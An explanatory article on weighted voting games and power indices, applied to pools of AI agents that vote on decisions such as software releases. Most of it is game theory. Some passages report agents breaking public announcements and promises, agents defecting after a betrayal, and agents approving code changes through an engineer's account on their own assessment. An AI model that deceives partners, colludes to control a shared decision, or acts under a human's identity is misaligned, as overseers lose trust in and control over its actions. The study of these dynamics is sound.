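# Weighted voting games as a model of which AI agents control a shared decision

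## What is a weighted voting game, and how does it describe a pool of AI agents?

A weighted voting game is a mathematical model of a yes-or-no vote in which some voters may cast more votes than others. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve when their members act together. At a shareholders' meeting, for example, each owner casts one vote per share, and a resolution passes if the shares voted for it reach a set total. The model can also describe a group of AI agents that must make a joint decision, such as whether to release a software change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with the software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat.

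The model includes only the voting rule, which is enough to determine which groups of agents can force a result. It leaves out persuasion, competence and motive.

### Players, weights and quota

The *players* are the voters. Each player casts a number of votes, called its *weight*, and a proposal passes when the weights of those in favour add up to at least the *quota*. A game with quota q and three players of weights a, b and c is usually written [q; a, b, c]. A *coalition* is any group of players, whether or not they have agreed on anything. A coalition S wins if its combined weight, w(S), is at least q, and loses otherwise.

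A *pool* is the set of agents entitled to vote on a decision. Suppose a pool has nine agents. The people or organisations that run them are called *operators*, and here operator X runs four agents, Y runs three and Z runs two. Each agent has one vote, and a release needs five. As a game among agents, this is [5; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Any five agents can pass a release, whoever runs them, and there are 126 ways to choose five from nine.

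Now suppose that each operator's agents always vote the same way, perhaps because the operator gives them the same instructions. Each set of agents is then a *bloc*, and the game becomes the three-player game [5; 4, 3, 2], in which X has four votes, Y has three and Z has two. No bloc can reach the quota of five alone, but any two can reach it together, since X and Y have seven votes, X and Z have six, and Y and Z have five.

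The same coalitions win in [2; 1, 1, 1], where three equal voters decide by majority. X has twice as many agents as Z, but X's four votes never achieve anything that Z's two would not achieve in the same place. Because players with such different weights can have equal control, even in a game with three players, researchers measure control separately, using power indices.

### Simple games

Weighted voting games are a type of *simple game*. In a simple game, every coalition either wins or loses, and adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Definitions usually also require that the full set of players wins and the empty set loses. Any rule with non-negative weights and an attainable quota above zero meets these conditions, since an extra member cannot lower the total weight.

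Some sensible simple games cannot be described by any weights. Suppose three agents (S1, S2, S3) check security, three others (F1, F2, F3) check functionality, and a release needs two approvals from each panel. The coalitions {S1, S2, F1, F2} and {S1, S3, F1, F3} both win. If the first gives F2 to the second in exchange for S3, they become {S1, S2, S3, F1} and {S1, F1, F2, F3}. Both now lose, because each has only one approval from one of the panels. But the swap doesn't change the combined weight of the two coalitions, so if both reached the quota before it, at least one must still reach it afterwards. No assignment of weights can therefore describe the two-panel rule. It is still a simple game, and the definitions below apply to it.

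### Positions a player can hold

A *winning coalition* can pass a proposal whatever the others do. A *minimal winning coalition* is one that stops winning if any member leaves. In [5; 4, 3, 2], X and Y form a minimal winning coalition even though their seven votes are two more than they need, because the total falls below five if either bloc leaves. If the same seven agents were separate players, their coalition would not be minimal, because two of them could leave and the other five would still win.

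A *blocking coalition* is a group of agents that can stop any proposal by withholding its votes. A coalition can block if the votes of all the agents outside it add up to less than the quota. With nine agents holding one vote each and a quota of five, blocking takes five agents, the same number as winning. With a quota of six, four agents can block a proposal but cannot pass one.

A *pivotal voter* is one whose joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Z is pivotal when it joins Y in [5; 4, 3, 2], taking the total from three to five. Three special positions follow:

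- A *dictator* alone decides every vote. If one of Y's agents moved to X, the game would be [5; 5, 2, 2], and X would be a dictator.
- A *veto player* is one without whom nothing passes. X is a veto player in [6; 4, 3, 2], because Y and Z can muster only five.
- A *dummy* is never pivotal. Z is a dummy in [7; 4, 3, 2]: X and Y already have the seven votes, and neither of them can reach seven with Z's help alone.

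The last two examples use the same pool and differ only in the quota. Here is the full range of quotas from four upwards, with the operators voting as blocs.

| Quota | Winning coalitions | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X alone; any two; all three | X can pass a proposal, and so can Y and Z against it |
| 5 | any two; all three | all three operators hold the same position |
| 6 | X and Y; X and Z; all three | X is a veto player |
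| 7 | X and Y; all three | X and Y are veto players, Z is a dummy |
| 8 or 9 | all three | every operator is a veto player |

Raising the quota does not spread control evenly. Raising it from five to six gives the largest operator a veto, and raising it from six to seven means the smallest operator's two votes can never change the outcome.

Designers sometimes add a veto to a weighted rule, for instance by requiring one particular reviewer to agree. The result is still a weighted voting game, because the veto can be represented by adding the pool's total weight to both that reviewer's weight and the quota. If Z must approve every release in [5; 4, 3, 2], the rule becomes [14; 4, 3, 11]. Z can then reach the quota with either X or Y, but X and Y have only seven votes between them and cannot approve a release without Z.

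### Why the quota should exceed half

A game is *proper* if two coalitions with no member in common can never both win. The game with quota four in the table is not proper. X could pass a release with its four votes while Y and Z, with a combined five, passed a proposal to withdraw it, and both results would be valid under the rule.

If the quota is more than half of the total weight, two separate coalitions can't both win, because together they would need more votes than exist. If the quota is half or less, they may both be able to win. They always can when every agent has one vote, since two groups of the required size fit inside the pool. With unequal weights, a game can be proper even with a low quota. For example, [4; 7, 1, 1] is proper because no coalition can win without the bloc of weight 7.

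A quota of five out of nine also prevents deadlock, because whenever the pool divides into two sides, one of them wins. With a quota of six, if X opposed Y and Z, the pool would split four to five and neither side could pass anything. The outcome would then depend on the default, which for a software release is usually that the change stays out.

### Who is the player?

Every result depends on what counts as a player, and the arithmetic doesn't determine that choice. A player could be an *instance*, which is one running copy of an AI model; the model itself, which may have thousands of running instances; or the operator. Suppose operators X and Y both build their agents on model A, and Z builds on model B. The same nine ballots then give a different game for each choice of player. If the players are instances, the pool has nine equal voters. If they are operators, the game is [5; 4, 3, 2],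 and any two of the three control the decision. If they are models, the game is [5; 7, 2], which makes model A a dictator and model B a dummy.

Whether to treat each instance or each operator as a player depends on whose votes move together. The instance is the player if each one weighs the case separately and knowing one vote does little to help predict the next. If an operator writes the instructions and can change all its agents' votes at once, the operator is the player. Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by who governs them, and their categories are useful here too. Where one organisation governs every agent, counting by operator leaves a single player, so an internal vote among its agents may improve the decision but cannot shift control away from the organisation. Where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, the result is roughly like the 4-3-2 pool.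 In open environments, no central authority governs the agents, and it may be unclear who decides which agents can vote.

The reason to count by model is that agents running the same model may make the same mistakes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for AI validators that vote on changes to cloud infrastructure, treats validators from one model family as highly correlated, up to complete agreement in their errors, unless test data justify a lower estimate. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of nine language models, three from OpenAI and one each from six other developers. If models from one developer voted alike, a majority vote in that pool would be [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] instead of a game with nine equal votes. OpenAI's bloc would need two partners to win, while a coalition without it would need five of the other six models. Whether models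 from one developer do vote alike has to be tested, because a list of developers doesn't show it.

Voting systems often count something other than agents or people. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London start-up whose coding agents had no identities of their own and worked through the engineers' accounts on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. GitHub counted accounts, so each player in its rule was an account that either an engineer or an agent might be using.

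Event Horizon, a project that ran AI voters in 2025 inside Arbitrum DAO, an organisation whose members vote with blockchain tokens, openly defined the players in its pool by allowing one agent for each person or organisation represented. In the wider organisation, the pool acted as a single large voter whose weight was the number of tokens delegated to it. As more than 150 agents joined, Event Horizon offered to abstain from contentious votes in which the pool was likely to be pivotal, meaning that its vote would decide the outcome. Arbitrum DAO's members later cut the delegation to 100,000 tokens and took back 6.9 million, according to an update on the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

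### Where AI systems already vote

Language models commonly vote when the task is to find an answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems reach a decision by majority voting, by a judge or by consensus. Liu and colleagues call majority voting the standard method and propose a way to stop the vote early. Their procedure consults five of the nine models first, then adds one at a time until the leading answer has more votes than the runner-up could reach with every remaining vote. On a yes-or-no question, this happens exactly when five models agree and so form a winning coalition. The procedure consulted an average of 5.84 models per question and matched the accuracy of the full vote.

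A weighted voting game doesn't fit a vote with more than two possible answers, though. If nine models vote and the most popular answer wins, an answer with four votes has already won when two rivals have two votes each and one model has yet to vote. Under a quota of five, four votes would lose. Much of the voting in this literature allows more than two answers, so the games describe it only after someone has reduced the question to a proposal that passes or fails.

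Votes that accept or reject an action are rarer. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a review of published designs, counted voting-based cooperation in three cases, or 2.8%. The pattern is well documented, though. CSIRO's *Voting-based Cooperation*, an entry in a catalogue of agent designs from Australia's national science agency, allows equal votes or weights by role. It lists as a drawback that particular agents may gain a majority of the decision rights, which is the position of a dictator in a weighted voting game.

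*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a code-review protocol in which three agents each accept or reject a change without seeing each other's output, and a meta-reviewer then receives all three verdicts. If the meta-reviewer can overrule the three agents, it is the only player and they are its advisers. A prototype by He and Yu is closer to a true weighted vote. It adds up approvals weighted by expertise and confidence, raises the threshold for riskier changes, and lets some roles veto. On held-out trials from a set of 500 scenarios, it approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single validator, but He and Yu report no live deployment.

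In 2026, ordinary software work began to accept approvals from AI reviewers, which is different from having them vote among themselves. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a team of agents that inspects each pull request (a proposed code change) but left approval as "still a human call". In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from its AI reviewer could count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. When it is on, the AI reviewer is a player with a weight of one.

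In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton reports that several specialised agents now review every pull request at Anthropic, that the company approves some code automatically and has people check a sample, and that whole codebases still require human approval. He also cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Clinton does not describe any count of the agents' verdicts, so there is no quota to analyse.

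The model's central case, in which several agents vote on a deployment and the tally decides, is still hypothetical, and no documented live system works that way. The closest claims come with little evidence. A Thomson Reuters article on AI advisers for executives mentions code-review tools that use majority voting for routine decisions and unanimity for irreversible ones. AskBaily's *Multi-agent quorum*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes a two-out-of-three rule for irreversible actions on its marketplace. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) recommends replacing routine human approval with agent sign-off, which would not need a vote.

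The best-documented case of agents' approvals deciding what ships involves a quota of one. At the start-up that Manji studied, a change needed one approval from an account other than its author's. If one of the two engineers wrote the change, either the technical lead's account or the other engineer's could approve it alone, so the rule was [1; 1, 1]. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main codebase, excluding those from an automated dependency bot. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through the lead's account, and 43 of the 71 had reached production by the end of the period. Some of those approvals passed on the lead's decision and others rested on the agent's own assessment, but Manji kept no record of which.

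## How does a coalition gain control by adding members from the pool?

At the start-up Manji studied, one approval was enough, so no account needed a partner. Under a higher quota, an agent has to find others who will vote with it. Suppose the pool and the quota stay fixed while one coalition recruits members from the pool one at a time, and assume for now that members always vote together once they join.

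### From losing to blocking to winning

With nine agents and a quota of five, a coalition needs five members either to block a decision or to win one, so it gains both powers when its fifth member joins.

In a pool of ten agents with one vote each, a coalition needs six members to win a majority vote but only five to block one, because the five agents left outside are too few to pass anything. With a two-thirds quota, it needs seven to win and four to block. In general, if there are n such agents and the quota is q, a coalition needs q members to win and n − q + 1 to block, which is the smallest number that leaves fewer than q agents outside. A growing coalition can therefore block before it can win whenever q is more than (n + 1)/2.

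| Pool | Quota | Members needed to block | Members needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 agents | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 agents | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 agents | 6 (two-thirds) | 4 | 6 |
| 30 agents | 20 (two-thirds) | 11 | 20 |
| 9 agents | 9 (unanimity) | 1 | 9 |

A coalition that can block proposals but not pass them can only force the default outcome, which may be much worse than what it wanted. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played three representatives, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative made the only offer, and a single no vote gave every group a fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the first, second and third groups. The second representative asked for a plan paying 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and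 every group received the fallback.

In the final experiment, 83 of 120 offers would have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative vetoed all 83. In every game, it had asked beforehand for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The vetoes are less surprising because Ali had screened the model for rejecting losing offers, but they show how little a veto helps a voter who can't also choose the proposal.

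### What is one more recruit worth?

Among nine equal agents with a quota of five, the fifth agent to join a coalition is pivotal. Its vote counts the same as each of the first four, and a different order could make another agent pivotal. The order can still matter in bargaining, because an agent that knows the coalition already has four members can ask for more than an agent approached at the start.

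If every agent votes, each recruit is a former opponent, so each one shifts the margin by two votes. Suppose four agents favour a release and five oppose it. Converting one opponent makes the count five to four in favour. If three favour it and six oppose it, two conversions are enough for a simple majority, whereas it would take four new supporters from outside the pool. This double effect matters only under rules that compare the votes for and against. When a release needs five of the nine agents to vote for it, whatever the others do, persuading an abstainer helps as much as persuading an opponent.

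Recruiting a sixth member adds no control, because five agents can already pass or block any proposal. It may also weaken the existing members' control over the coalition. If the coalition decides its position by internal majority, the sixth member raises the number of votes needed from three to four.

### Do coalitions stop at the minimum?

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that coalitions should stop growing once they can win. *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta, 2023) quotes his *size principle*, which is that under certain conditions "only minimal winning coalitions occur". The conditions are that the game is zero-sum (the winners gain exactly what the losers lose), members can pay one another, and everyone is rational and has perfect information.

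Suppose nine agents vote on who gets 90 hours of computing time, and the winners share all of it equally. A winning coalition of five gives each member 18 hours. Adding a sixth member would reduce each share to 15 hours without making victory any more certain.

With blocs, Improta notes, political scientists have used "smallest" to mean either the fewest votes or the fewest partners. In [5; 4, 3, 2], every pair of operators is a minimal winning coalition, but Y and Z have exactly five votes, the lowest winning total. If partners divide the 90 hours in proportion to their votes, Y gets 54 hours with Z but about 39 with X, and Z gets 36 hours with Y but 30 with X. Y and Z therefore prefer each other, which leaves X, the largest operator, with no hours.

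Language models have behaved somewhat like this in a small experiment. Ali also had GPT-4.1 play 12 games with conflicting interests, each under two message conditions. Every menu included one plan that would benefit all three groups. Under majority rule, where two votes were enough, the proposer usually left the third group out. Of the 24 final offers, 15 passed, each with exactly two votes and at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

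The main objection to the size principle is that real coalitions are often larger than they need to be. Improta classified 698 cabinets that governed 20 West European countries between 1945 and 2021. Minimal winning coalitions made up 28.5% of them, and coalitions with more parties than necessary made up 31%. Most of the rest were minority governments or single-party majorities. Since minimal winning coalitions were nearly as common as oversized ones, the principle has some use, but it clearly doesn't always hold.

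Evidence from the United States appears more favorable to Riker's theory. *Detecting coalitions by optimally partitioning signed networks of political collaboration* (2019) inferred the controlling coalition in each session of Congress from 1979 to 2016 and found sizes that seemed consistent with the theory. This support is weak because in a legislature with two parties of similar size, the larger one will be close to the minimum winning size even if nobody is trying to keep it small.

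One explanation for oversized coalitions is that members may not keep their word. Volden and Carrubba (2004) tested five theories of coalition formation on data from 24 countries and concluded that oversized governments tend to form when coalition bargains are harder to maintain. Five votes are enough for control in the nine-agent pool, but a sixth member protects the coalition if one member breaks its promise. If each member independently keeps its promise 90% of the time, a coalition of five delivers at least five votes only 59% of the time, compared with 89% for a coalition of six and 97% for one of seven.

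For a pool of AI agents, the size principle seems most relevant when the agents vote on how to divide something scarce, such as computing time or a budget. When they vote on whether a software change is safe to release, those in favour usually lose nothing if another agent agrees, so they have no reason to keep their coalition small.

### Majorities inside a majority

Suppose five of the nine agents hold a private vote on each proposal, and all five then vote in the pool as their majority decided. Three agents can decide the private vote, and the group's five votes meet the quota, so those three control the pool even if the other six disagree. If the three make the same agreement among themselves, any two of them who agree can decide how the three vote, and therefore control the pool.

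Each inner agreement roughly halves the number of agents needed for control. In a pool of 1,001 agents, a majority is 501. One inner agreement lowers the number needed to 251, a second to 126 and a third to 64, about 6% of the pool.

A similar effect appears when every agent belongs to a subgroup and each subgroup sends a representative. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) describes nine voters in three counties of three. Each county chooses a representative by majority, and the representatives then vote by majority. Four of the nine voters can decide the result if two are in one county and two are in another. With many large groups, the minimum approaches a quarter of the population, because a coalition needs just over half the voters in just over half the groups.

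The share falls more slowly with each level when groups have three members, since a coalition needs two-thirds of each group it wins. But small groups leave room for more levels, so the final number can be much lower. With 729 agents in 27 groups of 27, control takes 14 agents in each of 14 groups, or 196. With six levels of groups of three, it takes 64. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that when every voter has the same role, a winning coalition needs at least about n^0.63 voters under nested majorities, which is 64 here, and at least the square root of n under any rule, which is 27.

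A coalition of this minimum size wins only if its members are in the right counties. Of the 126 ways to choose four supporters from the nine voters in three counties, only 27 put two supporters in each of two counties, and the supporters lose in the other 99. Whoever assigns agents to subgroups may therefore have more influence over the result than any of the agents do.

Assigning agents to groups at random usually works against a minority. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of voting models by the physicist Serge Galam, examines hierarchies in which randomly drawn groups elect representatives, who form new groups and vote again. With groups of three, if 40% of agents support a proposal, about 35% of first-level representatives would support it, followed by 28% at the second level and 20% at the third.

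Groups of four can tie, so the default matters again. Suppose 16 agents form four groups of four, and a tie at either level counts as a "no". A release then needs at least nine votes in favor, three in each of three groups. Four agents can block any release if two of them are in one group and two are in another.

Nesting also makes a vote slightly less accurate when voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) proves that direct majority voting is then right more often than a hierarchy with the same number of voters. For nine agents that are each right 60% of the time, a direct vote is right 73.3% of the time, and a vote through three groups of three is right 71.6% of the time.

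Designers of agent systems use subgroups mainly because discussion among many agents produces too much text. In *On the Discussion of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a "conquer and merge" discussion method intended for larger numbers of agents. Tillmann describes a design of this kind, in which groups vote by majority, representatives carry the results upwards, and an additional language model acts as secretary and merges them. Secretaries can also deactivate agents that don't align with the emerging consensus, which can change which coalitions win.

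### Control in every committee

A coalition that controls the full pool may be outvoted when a decision goes to a committee. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, defines a *stably decisive* coalition as one whose members can force the decision in every committee that includes at least one of them. Under majority voting, each member must outweigh all the non-members combined, because a committee might consist of that one member and all the non-members.

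Mierzewski's example is a college council in which each department has as many votes as it has faculty members. Computer Science has 30, Mathematics 25, English 10, History 4, Anthropology 3, Drama 2 and Fine Arts 2. Computer Science and Mathematics form the smallest stably decisive coalition, because each has more votes than the other five departments combined, which have 21. If only those five vote, no smaller group of them is stably decisive. English comes closest, with 10 votes against 11 for the other four.

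No set of weights would reproduce the original council's pattern under a two-thirds rule, where a department needs more than twice its opponents' votes to prevail. In that council, History prevails over Anthropology, and Anthropology prevails over Drama and over Fine Arts. History does not prevail over Drama and Fine Arts together, because each side has four votes. Under the two-thirds rule, Anthropology would need more than twice the votes of each arts department, so it would have more votes than the two combined. History would need more than twice Anthropology's votes, so it would have more than twice the arts departments' combined votes and would prevail over them.

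Committees also change the position of the three operators. When all nine agents vote in blocs with a quota of five, X can achieve no more with its four votes than Z can with its two. But if some decisions go to committees of two operators that vote by majority, X outvotes Y or Z, and Y outvotes Z. X and Y are then the smallest stably decisive coalition. If the nine agents vote separately, only the whole pool is stably decisive, because one agent cannot outvote a single outsider.

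### What keeps members from defecting?

When three members of the bloc of five favour a release and two oppose it, the two dissenters still have to vote for it. If the four agents outside the bloc also oppose the release, one defection leaves it with four votes and defeats it.

*Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) analyses a mechanism in which voters form a bloc by voting for the same option and nominating one another. If a majority of voters prefer the same option, the bloc they form is stable because each member already gets its preferred outcome. Any effective bloc for the minority's option has to include someone from the majority, who gains by breaking it up.

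Dissenters may still stay in the bloc if they expect to win other votes. Suppose each agent is equally likely to favor or oppose each proposal, independently of the others. Without a bloc, the result matches a given agent's view about 64% of the time. With the bloc of five, it matches a member's view 69% of the time and an outsider's 50% of the time. If defecting would mean expulsion, members therefore have a reason to accept some defeats, unless the next vote is the last.

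A coalition may not be able to rely on promises alone. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six kinds of game over ten rounds. Each agent made a private plan, publicly announced an action and then acted. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. The same model could be reliable in one game and unreliable in another, so a good record on one kind of decision is poor evidence about other kinds. Not every broken announcement was selfish. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced the expensive meal and then nearly always chose the cheap one, which was better for the group.

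Models also differ in how they respond when someone else defects. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) found that after a first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually switched to defection for the rest of the trial, while Qwen and Llama agents usually did not. A coalition of Mixtral agents might therefore break up after one betrayal. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Grok agents cooperated only 16% of the time but rarely deceived anyone, whereas Qwen agents broke 13.3% of their 143 explicit promises. An agent that refuses to join is easier to plan around than one that joins and then defects. An operator can prevent such defections by having software cast all of a bloc's votes after the internal vote.

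*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is the most direct study of whether agents stay in coalitions. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. A team was worth more if its members had complementary skills, but it lost more value to coordination as it grew. Agents could switch teams one at a time for up to 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues counted the result as stable if no agent preferred to switch when asked about each alternative.

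When a prompt led agents through skills, benefits and costs, 73.2% of episodes ended in a stable arrangement, compared with 58.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 41.8% for a direct question and 28.3% for random assignment. Much of the difference seems to come from how consistently agents answered. They gave the same answer to a repeated comparison 86% of the time with the structured prompt and 64% of the time when asked directly. In one unstable episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team.

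These results rest on assumptions that fit teamwork better than voting. Each agent belongs to exactly one coalition and reports its preferences truthfully. The stability test covers only moves by one agent at a time, so it would miss a group that planned to leave together. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that agents decide independently, which may be wrong for two copies of the same model. Most importantly, an agent in this model cares only about its own team, whereas in a vote the winners' decision also applies to the losing side.

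The model also gives every member an equal share of the team's value, so outsiders cannot bid for members. If operators X, Y and Z could negotiate how to divide 90 hours of computing time under [5; 4, 3, 2], X and Y might agree to take 45 each. Z could then offer Y 50 hours and keep 40. X, left with nothing, could offer Z 45 and keep the other 45. Whatever division two operators agree on, the third can offer one of them more.

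## How do power indices measure each agent's control?

When three operators can keep outbidding one another, the voting rule alone doesn't determine which two will form a coalition. A power index therefore covers all possible coalitions and measures how often each voter would be pivotal, given an assumption about how likely each coalition is. The two main indices use different assumptions. Both give the operators in [5; 4, 3, 2] equal power, but their results often differ for other games.

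### The Shapley–Shubik index

Suppose voters join a coalition one at a time in a random order. The voter who turns the coalition from losing to winning is pivotal. Each ordering has exactly one pivotal voter, because the coalition starts out losing, ends up winning and never returns to losing as more voters join. A voter's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all orderings in which that voter is pivotal. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) to show how the rules of a legislature divide power among its members before anyone knows what they will vote on.

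The game [51; 50, 49, 1] has six orderings. The table identifies each voter by its weight.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99, 100 | 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51, 100 | 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99, 100 | 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | 50 |

The largest voter is pivotal in four of the six orderings, so its index is 2/3. The other two have an index of 1/6 each, even though one has 49 times as many votes as the other, because either can form a majority with the largest voter, but their combined 50 votes are not a majority.

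In [5; 4, 3, 2], the second operator to join is always pivotal. Each operator comes second in two of the six orderings, so each has an index of 1/3.

For larger games, it helps to group the orderings by the coalition S that has already formed when voter i arrives. If there are n voters and S has s members, those members can have arrived in s! orders (s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1), and the voters still to come can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. The index is therefore:

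φ(i) = the sum of s! (n − s − 1)! / n!, over every losing coalition S that voter i turns into a winning one

This formula doesn't weight all coalitions equally. Napel (2017) points out in *Voting Power* that with five voters, the factor is 1/5 when nobody or everybody else has already joined, but 1/30 when only a particular pair has.

### The Penrose–Banzhaf index

Now suppose that each of the other voters decides by tossing a fair coin. A voter's *Penrose–Banzhaf index* is the probability that its own vote then determines the result. The order of voting plays no part. The geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s, according to a history by Felsenthal and Machover (2004), *Voting Power Measurement*. The formula is:

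β(i) = η(i) / 2^(n − 1)

Here η(i) is the number of *swings* for voter i, meaning coalitions of the other voters that lose on their own but win if i joins. The other n − 1 voters can form 2^(n − 1) coalitions.

In [51; 50, 49, 1], the two smaller voters can vote in four ways. The largest voter is pivotal in the three where at least one of them votes yes, so its index is 3/4. Each smaller voter is pivotal only when the largest votes yes and the other smaller voter votes no, so each has an index of 1/4. In [5; 4, 3, 2], each voter is pivotal when exactly one of the other two votes yes, so each has an index of 1/2.

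The index also determines how often a voter gets its way. Penrose found that if everyone votes by coin toss, the result matches voter i's vote with probability 1/2 + β(i)/2. A dummy therefore gets its way half the time, by luck, and each operator in [5; 4, 3, 2] gets its way 75% of the time. When the nine agents vote separately with a quota of five, an agent is pivotal if the other eight split four to four, which happens in 70 of 256 cases, or about 27%. The formula then gives the earlier figure of 64% for how often an agent gets its way without a bloc.

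These probabilities form the *raw*, or absolute, index, and they usually don't add up to 1. In [51; 50, 49, 1], they add up to 5/4. Dividing each by the total gives the *normalised* index, which here is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. In [5; 4, 3, 2], the normalised values are 1/3 each, the same as the Shapley–Shubik values.

Normalised values are convenient for comparing voters under one rule, but Napel warns that they can no longer be meaningfully interpreted as probabilities. They can also mislead when used to compare two rules. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, applied here to a release decision, three agents must all approve a release and a fourth has no vote. Each of the three has a raw index of 1/4 and a normalised index of 1/3. If the fourth agent gets a vote and the quota stays at three, each original agent's raw index rises to 3/8 while its normalised index falls to 1/4. The original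 agents are now pivotal more often because the other two approvals can come from any two of three agents instead of one particular pair. Felsenthal and Machover admit that they once made the common mistake of treating the normalised index as a share of a fixed quantity.

### Power to pass and power to block

Each index can give the same value to a voter who can pass any proposal alone and a voter who can only block proposals. Operator X can pass any proposal alone when the quota is four, but can only block proposals when the quota is six. Its raw Penrose–Banzhaf index is 3/4 and its Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3 under both quotas.

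The sociologist James Coleman separated the two kinds of power. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, counted every possible set of voters once, regardless of the order of voting. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the three resulting measures. If ω is the number of winning coalitions, they are:

- the pool's *power to act*, ω / 2^n, which is the probability that a proposal passes when everyone votes by coin toss
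- a voter's *power to block*, η(i) / ω, which is the share of winning coalitions that would lose without that voter
- a voter's *power to pass*, η(i) / (2^n − ω), which is the share of losing coalitions that would win with that voter's support

Coleman called the last two the power to prevent action and the power to initiate action. The table gives the value of every measure for the three operators, in the order X, Y, Z. A value shared by all three appears once.

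| Quota | Power to act | Power to block | Power to pass | Raw Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5/8 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

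The Shapley–Shubik values are the same for a quota of five as for unanimity, because they only measure the operators' power relative to one another. The raw Penrose–Banzhaf index falls from 1/2 to 1/4 under unanimity, since each operator is less able to change the result. By Coleman's measures, every operator can block any proposal under unanimity but can rarely get one passed. Leech shows that the raw index is the harmonic mean of the power to block and the power to pass. These two powers are equal when exactly half of all coalitions win, as they do with a quota of five out of nine.

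The same thing happens when the nine agents vote separately. Raising the quota from five to six increases each agent's power to block from about 27% to 43% and reduces its power to pass from 27% to 15%, but its Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/9.

Coleman's measures also work for quotas of half the votes or less. Leech defends such quotas with the example of a fire alarm that any member of a group can set off. At the start-up that Manji studied, the rule for an engineer's change was [1; 1, 1], so each account had a power to pass of 1 but a power to block of only 1/3. Both main indices give each account 1/2, so they don't show that neither account could be relied on to stop anything. For a pool that guards software releases, the power to pass is usually more dangerous than the power to block, because a developer can resubmit a change that the pool wrongly blocked.

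### What the indices assume about the votes

Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, interpreted both main indices as the probability that one voter's vote changes the result. The indices differ in what they assume about each voter's probability of voting yes. Under *independence*, each voter's probability can be anything from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to anyone else's. These probabilities average 1/2, so the model gives the same answer as if each voter tossed a fair coin, which is the Penrose–Banzhaf index. Under *homogeneity*, all voters share the same probability, which varies between proposals and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. This produces the Shapley–Shubik index.

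In [6; 4, 3, 2], for instance, X is pivotal unless Y and Z both vote no, so the probability that X is pivotal is 1 − (1 − p)². This equals 3/4 when p is 1/2 and averages 2/3 over all values of p. Y is pivotal when X votes yes and Z votes no, with probability p(1 − p), which equals 1/4 when p is 1/2 and averages 1/6. These are the two sets of values in the table.

The ratio between the indices grows with the size of the pool. With nine separate agents and a quota of five, an agent is pivotal 27% of the time under independence but only 11% of the time under homogeneity. With 1,001 agents and a quota of 501, the figures are 2.5% and 0.1%. Coin tosses tend to produce close votes, while a shared p often produces a lopsided vote that no single agent could change.

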